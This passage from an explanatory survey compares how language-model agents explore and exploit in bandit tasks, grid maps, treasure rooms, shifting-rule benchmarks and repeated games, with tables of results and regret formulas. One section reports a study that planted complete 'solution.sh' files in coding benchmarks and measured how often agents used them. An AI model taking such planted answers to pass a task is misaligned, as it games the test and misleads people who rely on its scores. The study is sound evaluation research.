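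The third form, which the paper calls algorithm-guided support, adds two numbers for each arm to the summary: UCB's estimate of the arm's reward and its bonus for uncertainty. In the film tasks the harness runs LinUCB's regressions and supplies the same two numbers for the current user. (No summary alone was tested there, because the matching statistics would be hard for a model to interpret.)

### When the harness does the statistics

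Nie and colleagues tested four Google models from 2024: two sizes of Gemma (2 billion and 9 billion parameters), Gemini 1.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared every pair of agents on every bandit, with 30 runs each. An agent won a comparison if its total reward was significantly higher. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each agent won.

| Agent | Plain bandits | Film tasks |
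|---|---|---|
| UCB or LinUCB | 90.6 | 96.4 |
| Pro, raw history | 45.5 | 7.1 |
| Pro, summary | 60.0 | – |
| Pro, algorithm's numbers | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| Flash, raw history | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Flash, summary | 34.8 | – |
| Flash, algorithm's numbers | 32.2 | 46.4 |
| Flash trained on UCB, raw history | 65.6 | 28.6 |

An agent's win rate depends on which other agents it is compared with. Of the 33 agents in the plain bandits, 14 were versions of the two small Gemma models, none of which won more than 10.5 per cent of its comparisons. An agent that always beat those 14 and never beat any of the others would have a win rate of 44 per cent. Each agent in the film tasks had only 28 comparisons, so LinUCB's 96.4 per cent means 27 wins.

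On the plain bandits, the summary helped both Gemini models, but adding the algorithm's numbers didn't help further. In the film tasks, the algorithm's numbers made a large difference. Without them, the model would have to estimate dozens of unknowns from up to 200 lines of text, so the low scores with raw history may reflect poor estimation as much as poor exploration.

When the prompt includes the two numbers for each arm, the task tests little exploration, because the model only has to add them and pick the arm with the largest total. A line of code could do this and match UCB, yet Pro won only 59.6 per cent of its comparisons. The shortfall measures whether the model treats the bonus as a reason to choose an arm. The result also depends partly on whether the model recognizes the method, because the sample prompts label the two numbers but don't tell the model to add them. The shortfall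 is similar to the knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2, where a model calculated the right arm and then chose another.

Nie and colleagues also tracked how often each agent chose the best arm and the least-chosen arm on yes-or-no bandits over 1,000 steps. If these are the 20-armed bandits, as the run length suggests, Pro with the summary had tried even its least-chosen arm about four times after 100 steps, like UCB. Over the next 900 steps, Pro tried that arm only about once more, while UCB tried its least-chosen arm three or four more times. Pro chose the best arm in 24 per cent of all steps and UCB in 65 per cent. Pro apparently tried every arm a few times and then settled too soon, like a player who gives each arm a fixed number of tries. Flash explored far less, leaving some arms untouched in many runs, and chose the best arm only 11 per cent of the time.

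### Training a model to copy UCB

A harness can supply an algorithm's numbers only if someone knows which algorithm to use, whereas training a model to imitate an algorithm requires only recordings of its runs. Nie and colleagues also trained Flash in this way, to predict UCB's next choice. The best version was trained on a single type of bandit, with 20 arms, clothing names and a gap of 0.2. Reading only the raw history, it won 65.6 per cent of its comparisons across all 16 plain bandits, more than any version of the larger Pro. Training on an easy five-armed bandit also helped on hard 20-armed ones, where Flash's win rate rose from 34.0 per cent with the summary to 48.4 per cent after training.

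In the film tasks, the trained model won 89.3 per cent of its comparisons when the prompt included the algorithm's two numbers during both training and testing. The same model won 28.6 per cent when the test prompt left them out, so training had mostly taught it to use those numbers. Some of the remaining wins may come from memory of the films instead of exploration, because the test users were new but the films and their hidden numbers were the same as in training.

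A model that copies UCB's choices may not learn UCB's method. In *When Greedy Wins*, a model with 7 billion parameters was trained with a reward for matching UCB's choices, and it then chose the best arm in 86 per cent of steps, compared with 81 for UCB. Its written reasoning showed that it had changed the formula. UCB's bonus was C√(ln t / n), where C is a constant, t is the step number and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. This bonus rises slowly while an arm goes untried, so UCB eventually tries it again. The model replaced ln t with ln(n + 1), which stays the same until the model tries the arm again, so it could abandon a good arm for ever. In 6 of 64 runs, it never chose the best arm after the halfway point (a suffix failure), compared with 3 for UCB. These counts are too small to establish a difference, but the changed formula is a reason to expect one over longer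 runs.

### Fitting a curve to regret

A single total doesn't show whether an agent is still learning. To separate agents that improve from those that don't, Nie and colleagues fitted this function to each agent's cumulative regret:

f(T) = λ₁(ln T)^α / Δ + βT + λ₂

Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best, and the other four parameters are fitted. The first term flattens out over time, as regret does for UCB and Thompson sampling. The second grows by the same amount at every step. A good agent should have β = 0 and a small α.

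The parameter β is the loss per step that remains however long the agent runs. For example, if an agent gets stuck on a wrong arm in 30 per cent of its runs and the gap is 0.2, its average regret keeps growing by 0.06 per step, so β is 0.06.

Giving Pro the summary or the algorithm's numbers brought its β close to zero. After training, Flash had a β of zero and a lower α. The Gemma models had a positive β with nearly every method, and many more agents had one on the hard bandits. These values are more informative than a win rate, because an agent can beat every other agent and still have regret that grows steadily.

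However, a β of zero doesn't prove that the agent is learning. When α is about 5.7, the first term grows tenfold between step 100 and step 1,000, as a straight line through zero would. The two terms can therefore describe almost the same curve over a run of that length, so α and β have to be read together. A curve fitted to 1,000 steps also can't show what the agent would do in the next 10,000.

### Low regret from a lucky label

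The arm names in BanditBench are unrelated to the rewards. Austin and colleagues made the names helpful in some runs and misleading in others. Besides a version about clothes, they used a plain three-armed bandit with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25. Qwen3-32B's scaled regret was 0.00 when the best arm was labelled "Highest" and 0.79 when the worst arm had that label. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's regret rose from 0.13 to 0.27.

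A player can get the perfect score of 0.00 only by not exploring. A run has ten steps, so the worst possible regret is 10 × 50 = 500 points. A player who tries each arm once loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 points, or 0.15 of that maximum, even if every later choice is the best arm. UCB scores exactly 0.15. Any score below 0.15 therefore means that the player left at least one arm untried and was lucky. Qwen3-32B tried only one arm in every run with helpful labels.

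Its strategy would be reasonable if labels were reliable enough. Based on these two scores, trusting the label beats checking if the label is right more than about 81 per cent of the time. Over 100 steps, checking lowers the score by only 0.015, so the label would have to be right about 98 per cent of the time for trusting it to be better. A benchmark with only helpful labels can't distinguish a model that weighs the label's reliability against the loss from checking from one that never considers checking.

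Gemini tried nearly all the arms with both kinds of label, and the change in its score is less certain. Each score is an average of ten runs, so a single run spent entirely on the worst arm would add almost 0.09 to it.

Warning Qwen3-32B in the prompt that labels might mislead cut its regret with misleading labels from 0.79 to 0.47. Adding an instruction to explore cut it further to 0.25 but raised regret with helpful labels from 0.00 to 0.17. The model then tried all three arms in every run, following the instruction rather than deciding for itself whether to explore. When the prompt gave the history as a raw list instead of a summary, regret with misleading labels rose to 1.00, perhaps because the summary shows untried arms with a count of zero.

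Even a bare number can act as a label. *TextBandit*, which gives feedback only in words such as "you earned a token", has a two-armed version in which machine 2 is always better. A model that tends to answer "2" would do well without learning anything, so Qwen3-4B's score of 89 per cent may not reflect skill. The reported rewards are also doubtful, because that model's total of 11,150 tokens over 12,500 choices exceeds the 8,125 expected from always choosing the better machine.

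### Giving the model only half the job

*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately. In the exploitation tests, the model received a finished record of results and had to make the best choice for the current step. With five plain arms and a raw list of results, GPT-5 mini always picked the arm with the highest average. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 made more mistakes when the list was longer and the arms' averages were closer together, which helps explain their earlier failures with raw history.

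Context made the task harder. Harris and Slivkins adapted BanditBench's film task, using 20 films, 200 past steps and rewards from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2 earned an average reward of 3.46, compared with 4.06 for a linear regression. When the harness showed only the ten past users most similar to the current one, GPT-5.2's average rose to 3.83 and that of the much smaller GPT-5 nano rose from 2.73 to 3.86, so the selection of past users affected the reward more than the choice of model.

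The regression had an advantage because these rewards are linear by construction, but it also did better in a test with nonlinear rewards. In that test, the model had to choose an action in a room described in words. Pressing the green button, for instance, gave a high reward only if it was morning and there was no bear. The regression found the best action about 70 per cent of the time, more often than GPT-5.2.

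GPT-5.2 had no tools in these tests, and GPT-4 with access to Python did better than it on a small numerical task. A current agent that can write and run code could use it to fit the regression, and the test would then measure whether the agent did so. Tools did not always help, since GPT-4o with Python did worse in the room task than every other version of GPT-4o.

In the exploration tests, the model proposed a short list of options and UCB then chose among them for 1,000 steps. Ten films chosen from 1,682 by the small model Mistral-7B earned an average of 735 points out of a possible 1,000, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 films, Mistral-7B earned 675, compared with 617 for one random film from each of 19 genres. GPT-4o did well at proposing titles for scientific papers from their abstracts, where the reward was similarity to the real title. The main rival method could only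 pick titles of other papers, so it was easy to beat.

Harris and Slivkins conclude that models are useful for exploring and weaker at exploiting. This seems to contradict the findings on plain bandits, largely because Harris and Slivkins use "exploring" to mean proposing options before seeing any reward. A good list of options therefore came from prior knowledge, as Qwen3-32B's perfect score did, while UCB did all the learning from feedback. Models can also be poor at proposing options when the options have no meaning to draw on. In Karim and Keon's simulated laboratory, scrambled letters stood for the parts of a protein. On one set of real data, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates with 60 measurements. It made a much better final pick when given a list of untried candidates.

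## Maps with hidden tasks: telling exploration errors from exploitation errors

In a bandit problem, every option is visible from the start and one step away. On a map, an agent has to travel to find out what is there, and may have to come back later to use what it found. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds a test around this difference. Its scoring rule labels wasted moves as exploration errors, exploitation errors or both, using only the agent's moves, not its reasoning.

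### The map and its tasks

The map is a grid of cells, some blocked. The agent moves one cell at a time and learns only its position, which directions are open, and whether its current cell holds a task. Some tasks are complete as soon as the agent reaches them, while others require it to complete other tasks first. One task is the goal. If the agent reaches a task too early, it learns what the task requires and has to return later. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so the agent can't use prior knowledge to guess their order.

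A program generates the maps, with four, six or eight tasks each. Maps with sparser tasks and wider corridors require more searching. The agent may take up to three times as many steps as the map has open cells. This limit is generous, because an agent that keeps a map can visit all n open cells in at most 2(n − 1) steps by following each branch to its end and backing out. At least n + 2 steps remain for return trips, so the test requires careful record-keeping more than clever search.

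### How the rule classifies a move

At every step, the rule determines which destinations would be useful. These can be frontier cells, which the agent knows it can enter but hasn't visited, or waiting tasks, which the agent has found and could now complete by going back.

| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is waiting | Frontier cells | Exploration error |
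| The goal is waiting | The goal's cell | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are waiting, no frontier is left | Cells of waiting tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other tasks are waiting, some frontier is left | Both kinds | Both errors |

A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any useful destination. The rule doesn't require the agent to choose the best destination, because which one is best depends on parts of the map that the agent hasn't seen.

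This leaves a loophole. With useful cells on both sides, an agent could walk back and forth for ever and get closer to one of them each time. When there are several destinations, the rule therefore also computes a stale score S over the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a waiting task:

S = c + e + n

- c = (different passages used) − (different cells visited) + 1, which is the number of loops the agent has closed.
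- e adds up, over all passages, the crossings beyond the second.
- n adds up, over all cells, the visits beyond the second.

A move that raises S counts as wasted even if it brings the agent closer to something. The allowance of two crossings comes from graph theory and reflects that an efficient explorer may need to go down a passage and back once.

### A worked example

In an example map with six cells, cells 1 to 5 form a row and cell 6 is attached to cell 4. Task A is in cell 5 and has no prerequisite, task B is in cell 1 and requires A, and the goal G is in cell 6 and requires B. The agent starts in cell 2 with 18 moves.

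| Moves | Path | Useful destinations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2→1 | 1, 3 | New cell; finds B, which needs A |
| 2 | 1→2 | 3 | Closer to 3 |
| 3 | 2→1 | 3 | Farther from 3: exploration error |
| 4–7 | 1→2→3→4→5 | The next new cells | Completes A, so B is now waiting |
| 8–10 | 5→4→3→4 | 1, 6 | Each move is closer to 1 or 6 |
| 11–12 | 4→3→4 | 1, 6 | Third and fourth crossings: each counts as both errors |
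| 13 | 4→6 | 1, 6 | New cell; finds G, which needs B |
| 14 | 6→4 | 1 | Closer to 1 |
| 15 | 4→5 | 1 | Farther from 1: exploitation error |
| 16–18 | 5→4→3→2 | 1 | Closer to 1, but the moves run out |

The agent could usefully explore during the first 13 moves, and 3 of them were exploration errors, a rate of 0.23. It could exploit from move 8 on, and 3 of those 11 moves were exploitation errors, a rate of 0.27. Without the four wasted moves and the two that undid them, the agent would have reached the goal on move 17.

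Moves 9 and 10 also achieved nothing, but the rule allows one return trip. The agent would have saved two moves by going from cell 4 back to B before looking into cell 6. The rule allows either order because the agent couldn't know the goal was in cell 6.

### What the correlation supports

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with 216 runs each. They compared the models' success rates with the logarithms of their error rates. Exploration error accounted for nearly all the variation in success (R² = 0.947), and exploitation error for almost none (R² = 0.006).

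With 13 models, a standard 95 per cent interval puts the first figure above 0.8. The second is much less certain, as the same kind of interval for exploitation error reaches an R² of about 0.36, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

Part of the strong correlation also comes from how the task works. An agent can't reach the goal without finding it, so poor searching is bound to cause failures. Failure can also raise the error rate, since a lost agent keeps wandering until its moves run out, while a successful run stops. An agent that finds little rarely has a task waiting, so it has few chances to make an exploitation error and can fail with a low exploitation error rate. Park and colleagues accept that the rates depend on the path each agent takes, and advise against using them alone to compare agents.

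The exploitation measure has another weakness. When Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 maps that demanded more exploration, it made more exploration errors, but its exploitation errors didn't clearly follow the demand for exploitation. The measure may fail to predict success simply because it responds so weakly to what it should measure.

Experiments that change only one thing for the same model give better evidence of causation. GPT-4.1 made the fewest exploration errors and succeeded most often when given an added one-sentence instruction to prioritize exploration. A sentence favouring exploitation reduced exploitation errors instead.

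A change to the harness had a larger effect. It added a summary of visited cells, frontier cells and waiting tasks to each prompt, all of which the agent could have worked out from its own history. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63 to 93 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 52 to 89 per cent. GPT-4.1's exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05, and its exploitation error rate from 0.16 to 0.04. Many of the exploration errors were therefore probably failures to keep track of visited cells, which lead to the same moves as a failure to seek new ones.

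On four maps about cooking pasta, giving tasks meaningful names raised GPT-4.1's successes from 3 to 9 of 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's successes stayed at 5 of 20, and it made more exploration errors.

Success rate no longer distinguishes the best models, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded 100 per cent of the time. They still behaved differently: Claude tended to head straight for known tasks in the second half of a run, while Gemini kept entering new cells on the way.

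### What a perfect exploiter could earn

Counting wasted moves doesn't measure the value of what the agent found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) measures that value directly. In its Treasure Rooms, an agent walks through a grid of rooms, some containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. It can collect up to three balls per episode within a limited number of moves. The layout stays the same over many episodes and the agent remembers earlier episodes, so it can give up points now to learn where the best balls are.

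After each episode, a program works out the most that anyone could earn using only what the agent has seen so far. Call this amount K, the agent's actual reward R, and the best possible reward on the full map R*. Then

exploration gap = R* − K

exploitation gap = K − R

The two gaps add up to the regret, R* − R. In the paper's small example, the best possible reward is 15. An agent first earns 9, the most its knowledge allows, so its regret of 6 is entirely exploration gap. In the next episode it takes a detour and earns only 3, but discovers a route worth 12. Its exploration gap halves to 3, although its regret doubles to 12, which on its own would suggest that the agent had got worse.

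The models date from 2024, so the results are out of date, but they show how much the choice of measure matters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored more per episode than OpenAI's o1-mini, 13.1 points to 11.8, but what o1-mini had found was worth more, 19.4 points to 15.0. The task was to gather information, so o1-mini did better. Only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended with a smaller exploration gap than a player moving at random. The random player visited 69 per cent of the rooms, and GPT-4o visited 54 per cent.

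This measure depends on what the agent learned, while the one from Park and colleagues counts the moves it wasted while learning, so the two can give completely different results. In the six-cell example, the agent had seen every cell by move 13. A perfect exploiter with that knowledge could start again and finish in 11 moves, so the exploration gap is zero, although nearly a quarter of the agent's exploring moves were errors.

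The perfect exploiter has to be a program that can find the best route, which is feasible on a small map but not for most office or software work. When Grams and colleagues replaced it with a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, the measurements became unreliable. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) uses an imperfect exploiter but keeps it fixed. Different models explore text worlds, and the same small model, Qwen3-4B, then attempts the tasks with and without the information they found. Poor exploration sometimes lowered Qwen3-4B's success, which can't happen with a perfect exploiter because it ignores useless information.

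### Early commitment and unused budget

The three tasks in *Failing to Explore* remove the exploitation step, because an agent's score is the best value it has seen by the end, divided by the highest possible value. Each task contains decent results that are easy to find early, which act as traps, and the designers can make the traps more or less tempting.

- In HillSearch, the agent picks points between 0 and 10 and sees the height of a hidden curve there. The curve has seven broad hills no higher than 5 and one narrow peak of 20.
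- In TreeSearch, the agent uncovers a tree of 772 nodes, one neighbour at a time. Three of the six main branches start with high rewards and then level off. The other three start low and end much higher.
- In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of one condition that depends on four switches, and partial success on it gives no signal.

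The table shows average scores with 48 queries. For some agents, the budget was split into four separate runs of 12, and only the best result counted.

| Player | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, four runs of 12 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, four runs of 12 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
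| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The split runs give the clearest evidence of early commitment. They share no information, and a single run of 48 queries could include every query made in the four short runs. A perfect player therefore can't gain from splitting, yet splitting raised GPT-5's TreeSearch score from 0.63 to 0.94. In the long runs, GPT-5 seems to have used most of its queries going down whichever branch it entered first. If it picked a main branch at random at the start of each of the four short runs, it would miss all three good ones only about 6 per cent of the time.

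Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini gained little from longer runs, improving much more slowly than the simple programs as the budget grew. Replacing the history with a periodic summary raised Qwen2.5-7B's HillSearch score from 0.33 to as much as 0.62. However, the summary listed the stretches of the curve that the agent hadn't tried, so the harness handled part of the exploration.

The simple programs are a demanding comparison because their settings suit landscapes with hidden peaks. The HillSearch program spreads 80 per cent of its queries over the whole range before searching any part of it closely. On a curve with a single broad hill, that would waste most of those queries. The models also had little opportunity to reason, and GPT-5 ran only with minimal reasoning. However, medium reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse on HillSearch and TreeSearch.

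### Solutions left in plain sight

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and makes finding things trivially easy. It places a complete solution to each task inside the environments of three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and in SWE-Bench Verified, the solution is a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle notes, payments and messages in simulated apps, it is a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution.

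They then recorded how often the solution appeared in the agent's text and how often the agent did anything with it, such as opening the file. For several attempts at a task, both rates use the same formula. If c of n attempts count as successes, the chance that at least one of k attempts drawn from them succeeds is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If an agent opens the file in 3 of 10 attempts, the rate is 0.30 for one attempt and 1 − 21/45 = 0.53 for two. The table gives rates for single attempts.

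| Benchmark and model | Solution appeared | Agent used it | Tasks solved without it | Tasks solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 78.6% | 49.9% | 44.6% | 62.0% |
| SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| SWE-Bench, GLM-4.7 | 53.4% | 5.9% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |
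| AppWorld, GLM-4.7 | 100.0% | 0.3% | 63.3% | 62.3% |

An agent might have good reasons to ignore such a file, such as suspecting a trap or regarding copying the answer as cheating. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning after each ignored solution. The language model found no case of suspicion, and agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 5 per cent of cases. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning didn't mention the solution in at least about 97 per cent of cases. Written reasoning may leave out a motive, but more reasoning also led agents to use the solution more often. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11 per cent of attempts with low reasoning effort and 37 per cent with high.

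The agents could use the solutions. When instructed in the prompt to find and run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95 per cent of attempts and solved 82 per cent of the tasks. A more explicit file name made no difference. On SWE-Bench, the agent opened the file in only 7 per cent of attempts even when the file name included an instruction to read it first.

Extra tools made the agents less likely to look around. Adding a file editor to the basic command line raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on SWE-Bench but cut its use of the solution from 17 to 11 per cent. The agents may have gone straight to editing because they had a tool for it. The study covers gpt-oss-120b, two GLM models and versions of Cohere's Command A, so it doesn't show whether the leading models of late 2026 behave the same way.

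### Is the problem finding things or using them?

Engländer and colleagues conclude that discovery isn't the bottleneck, whereas the correlation on the grid maps suggests that it is. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions. A file name in a folder listing is like a frontier cell, because the agent knows the file exists but not what is inside. By Park and colleagues' definition, opening the file would be exploration. An agent that ignores "solution.sh" has failed to explore by their definition, but failed to exploit by Engländer and colleagues' definition. AppWorld provides a clearer example of failing to use information, because the help text specifies exactly what the command returns.

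The tasks also differ in which steps are easy. On the grid maps, reaching a task may take dozens of moves, but every task the agent finds contributes to the goal and comes with an explanation of what it requires. In a software project, one command lists the files, but most are irrelevant, so ignoring nearly all of them is usually sensible. The placed solutions therefore test whether an agent recognizes something useful that it wasn't looking for, which the maps hardly require. The traps in *Failing to Explore* can't settle the question either, since an agent there gets full credit for anything it has seen.

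*ExplorationBench* (2026) measured separately how well the same agents find rules and how well they use them. It has two artificial worlds, a small programming language and a system of formal logic, each with a partly wrong manual. In the programming language, for example, a hidden rule alters every number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. An agent experiments for four rounds, and after each round it states the rules it has found and solves 70 new tasks without tools.

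In the logic world, finding the rules was the main difficulty. Systems that received the correct rules solved 96 to 100 per cent of the tasks, more than any system did by exploring. In the programming language, by contrast, agents solved only 73.4 per cent of the tasks for which they had stated every necessary rule correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 69.5 per cent when it received the full rules and did no experiments, but between 73.8 and 88.1 per cent after each of its three exploring runs. Experimenting seems to have given it practice that it didn't get from a list of rules.

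Exploration and exploitation can both limit performance, and which one matters more depends on the task and the model. The weak exploitation that Harris and Slivkins found came from estimating rewards, which neither the maps nor the placed solutions require. Averaging over models can also hide opposite faults, such as testing too much and testing too little in Karim and Keon's laboratory.

### Rules that change without notice

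*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules partway through a run without telling the agent, whereas the environments described so far in this section stay the same. Each run is a series of decisions in a field such as finance or manufacturing. In one run, the agent manages a production line, sees eight numbers for each order, and picks one of four responses, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the work elsewhere. Only three of the numbers matter, and the agent has to find out which ones and in which direction each matters.

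A run has 12 batches of eight cases. Before each batch, the agent may invent up to 16 test cases and see what each of the four responses would earn. After batch 5, 6 or 7, one of the three relevant numbers is replaced by another, and the effect of a second one reverses. The agent keeps its test results, but the harness removes the details of past cases and leaves only their payoffs.

For each case, the score p is the response's payoff minus the worst response's payoff, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs. The final score is (p − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average p of a random player. The numerator and denominator are each averaged over cases before dividing, and the result is expressed as a percentage. Random choices score 0 and perfect choices score 100.

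The best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.3. The other columns below show how scores changed in three variants, on which Gemini was not tested.

| Model | Score | Tests per run | Rules stay fixed | Past cases stay visible | Testing is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 99 | +0.6 | +4.7 | −7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 113 | +14.7 | +17.5 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 42 | +12.9 | −3.9 | +1.0 |
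| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 23 | +6.1 | +16.4 | −2.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6 | 13 | +2.2 | +15.9 | +1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 5 | +0.6 | +5.7 | −4.1 |

Across all eight models, the number of tests correlates with the score at about 0.92, almost as strongly as exploration error does with success on the grid maps. Better models choose to test more, but making models test more didn't help. When testing was compulsory, GPT-6 Luna's tests tripled to 68 and its score fell. This is a good reason not to treat the R² of 0.947 as a measure of how much an agent would improve if it were forced to explore.

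Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the tests matters more than their number, though they didn't measure quality directly. Visible past cases helped most models, but they also gave the models data without any testing, up to 88 cases by the last batch. Qwen3.8-27B did worse with them. It ran fewer than half as many tests and almost never repeated an old one, so it probably relied on cases from before the change.

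The six models that had learned something by then scored an average of 27 points lower in the first batch after the change. In the last two batches, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. GPT-6 Sol ran 99 tests when the rules changed and only 57 when they stayed fixed, with about the same overall score, which suggests that it noticed the change and spent more tests on it.

Models recognized a replaced number about three times as often as a reversed effect. In the production example, a stronger response was first needed when the order's line speed was falling, but later when it was rising. GPT-6 Sol ran two tests that differed only in line speed and showed the new direction, yet it still reported the old one at the end of the run.

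The cleanest way to detect such a change is to repeat an old test and compare the results. Among runs of the same model, those with more repeated tests tended to identify the changes better. On the grid maps, where nothing changes unless the agent acts, returning to places already visited soon counts as an error. The same classification would penalize a careful agent for rechecking in a world that can change.

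## Repeated games: regret when the opponent reacts

Unlike the environments so far, a game includes another player who may gain from the agent's mistakes. The payoff of an action depends on what that player does, which may be a response to the agent's earlier moves. The actions therefore have no fixed average payoffs, so regret must be measured against a different reference. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) took one from online learning theory and applied it to language models, mainly GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

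### The best fixed action in hindsight

Suppose that in round t action a would have paid rₜ(a), and that these payoffs can change in any way from one round to the next. If the agent plays aₜ in round t, its regret in hindsight is

R(T) = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

The first term is what the best single action would have earned if the agent had played it in every round. Regret can be negative here, unlike in a bandit with fixed averages, where no choice beats the best arm. For example, if two actions take turns yielding 10 and 0, each earns 500 over 100 rounds, while a player who follows the pattern earns 1,000 and has a regret of −500. An agent is "no-regret" if its regret per round shrinks to zero or below on every possible sequence of payoffs.

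Unlike a bandit, the main experiments also gave the model the loss for every action after each round, including actions it hadn't chosen. It therefore didn't need to explore, and the test measures only how well it used a complete record. The model answered with a probability for each action, and its score was the expected loss.

Follow-the-leader, which chooses the action with the lowest total loss so far, can do badly when losses alternate between actions. Suppose action 1 has a loss of 5 in the first round and action 2 has none. After that, a loss of 10 falls on action 2, then action 1, then action 2, and so on. Each action has the lowest total just before it incurs a loss of 10, so over 100 rounds the strategy loses at least 990, while always choosing action 1 would lose 495. The baselines were two standard algorithms that avoid this by randomizing. Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random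 noise to the totals before picking the lowest. Follow-the-regularized-leader, in its most common form, gives each action a probability proportional to exp(−η × total loss so far), where η sets how strongly it favours the leader.

### Two tests for slowing regret

No finite run can show what regret does in the limit, so Park, Liu and colleagues devised two tests. The first counts how often regret per round fell from one round to the next. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least s falls in a run of T rounds would be

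p = 2^−(T−1) × Σₖ₌ₛ^(T−1) C(T − 1, k)

A run of 25 rounds has 24 such changes, and 17 falls give a p of 0.03. The second test fits the line ln R(t) = β ln t + c. Regret grows in proportion to time when β is 1, and to the square root of time when β is 0.5. Any β below 1 counts in the agent's favour.

An agent that starts badly can pass both tests without improving afterwards. For example, if its regret is 11 in the first round and 1 in every later round, its total regret grows linearly. But its average regret per round falls at every step, from 11 towards 1, so the first test returns the smallest possible p. Over 100 rounds, the second gives a β of about 0.63. Passing the tests is also weak evidence because "no-regret" is a claim about every sequence, which one bad sequence would refute, and an experiment can only try some of them.

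### Where GPT-4 succeeded and failed

In the first experiments, the losses of two actions varied randomly or followed a straight line or a wave. GPT-4 passed the tests in most cases, sometimes with lower regret than the algorithms, while GPT-3.5 and the open models did worse. The longest runs had 500 rounds and used GPT-4o. To save money, these runs gave the model only each action's total loss so far. The table gives the fitted β.

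| Costs | GPT-4o | Regularized leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, bell curve | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Straight line | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

At a β of 0.85, doubling the length of a run multiplies regret by 1.8, compared with 1.5 at 0.60. Since the agent that never improves has a β of 0.63 over 100 rounds, 0.85 is not much evidence of learning.

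The totals may have held GPT-4o back. In another test, costs alternated for a while and then always fell on action 1. GPT-4 had negative regret when it saw the full history, but much higher regret than the algorithms when it saw only totals, which hide the order of events. In the five-armed bandit, the prompt that worked had included the summary. So a harness that helps when averages are fixed can hurt when the pattern over time matters.

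GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo failed on two other sequences, with 20 runs each. In one, the high-loss action still alternated, but its loss was a random number between 9 and 10, while the other action's loss slowly fell towards zero. In the other, the environment set the losses after the model gave its probabilities, assigning 10 to whichever action the model favoured and 0 to the other. In both cases, neither test could rule out that regret grew in proportion to time.

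The first failure is more surprising because both actions have nearly the same total loss, so a player who tossed a coin every round would have only a few points of regret. In the second sequence, a player who puts all its probability on one action loses 10 every round, while the better of the two actions loses at most 5 per round on average, so the player's regret grows by at least 5 per round. Only a player who keeps its probabilities close to even, and shifts them as losses come in, can do well.

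In the game experiments, several models played each other repeatedly. They played six types of two-player game, 20 times each, as well as 50 random three-player games and 50 random four-player games. Each model saw what each of its own actions would have earned in each past round, but not the table of payoffs. Regret grew more slowly than time in every type of game, and for most games it was often lower than the algorithms' regret.

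The study also tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the hard five-armed bandit, where they saw only the chosen arm's reward. In 20 per cent of its runs, GPT-4o never chose the best arm in the second half. That figure fell to zero when the harness supplied a standard estimate of every arm's reward, calculated by dividing the observed reward by the probability of choosing that arm. As with the summaries in BanditBench, part of the improvement comes from the harness.

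### Training a model to have less regret

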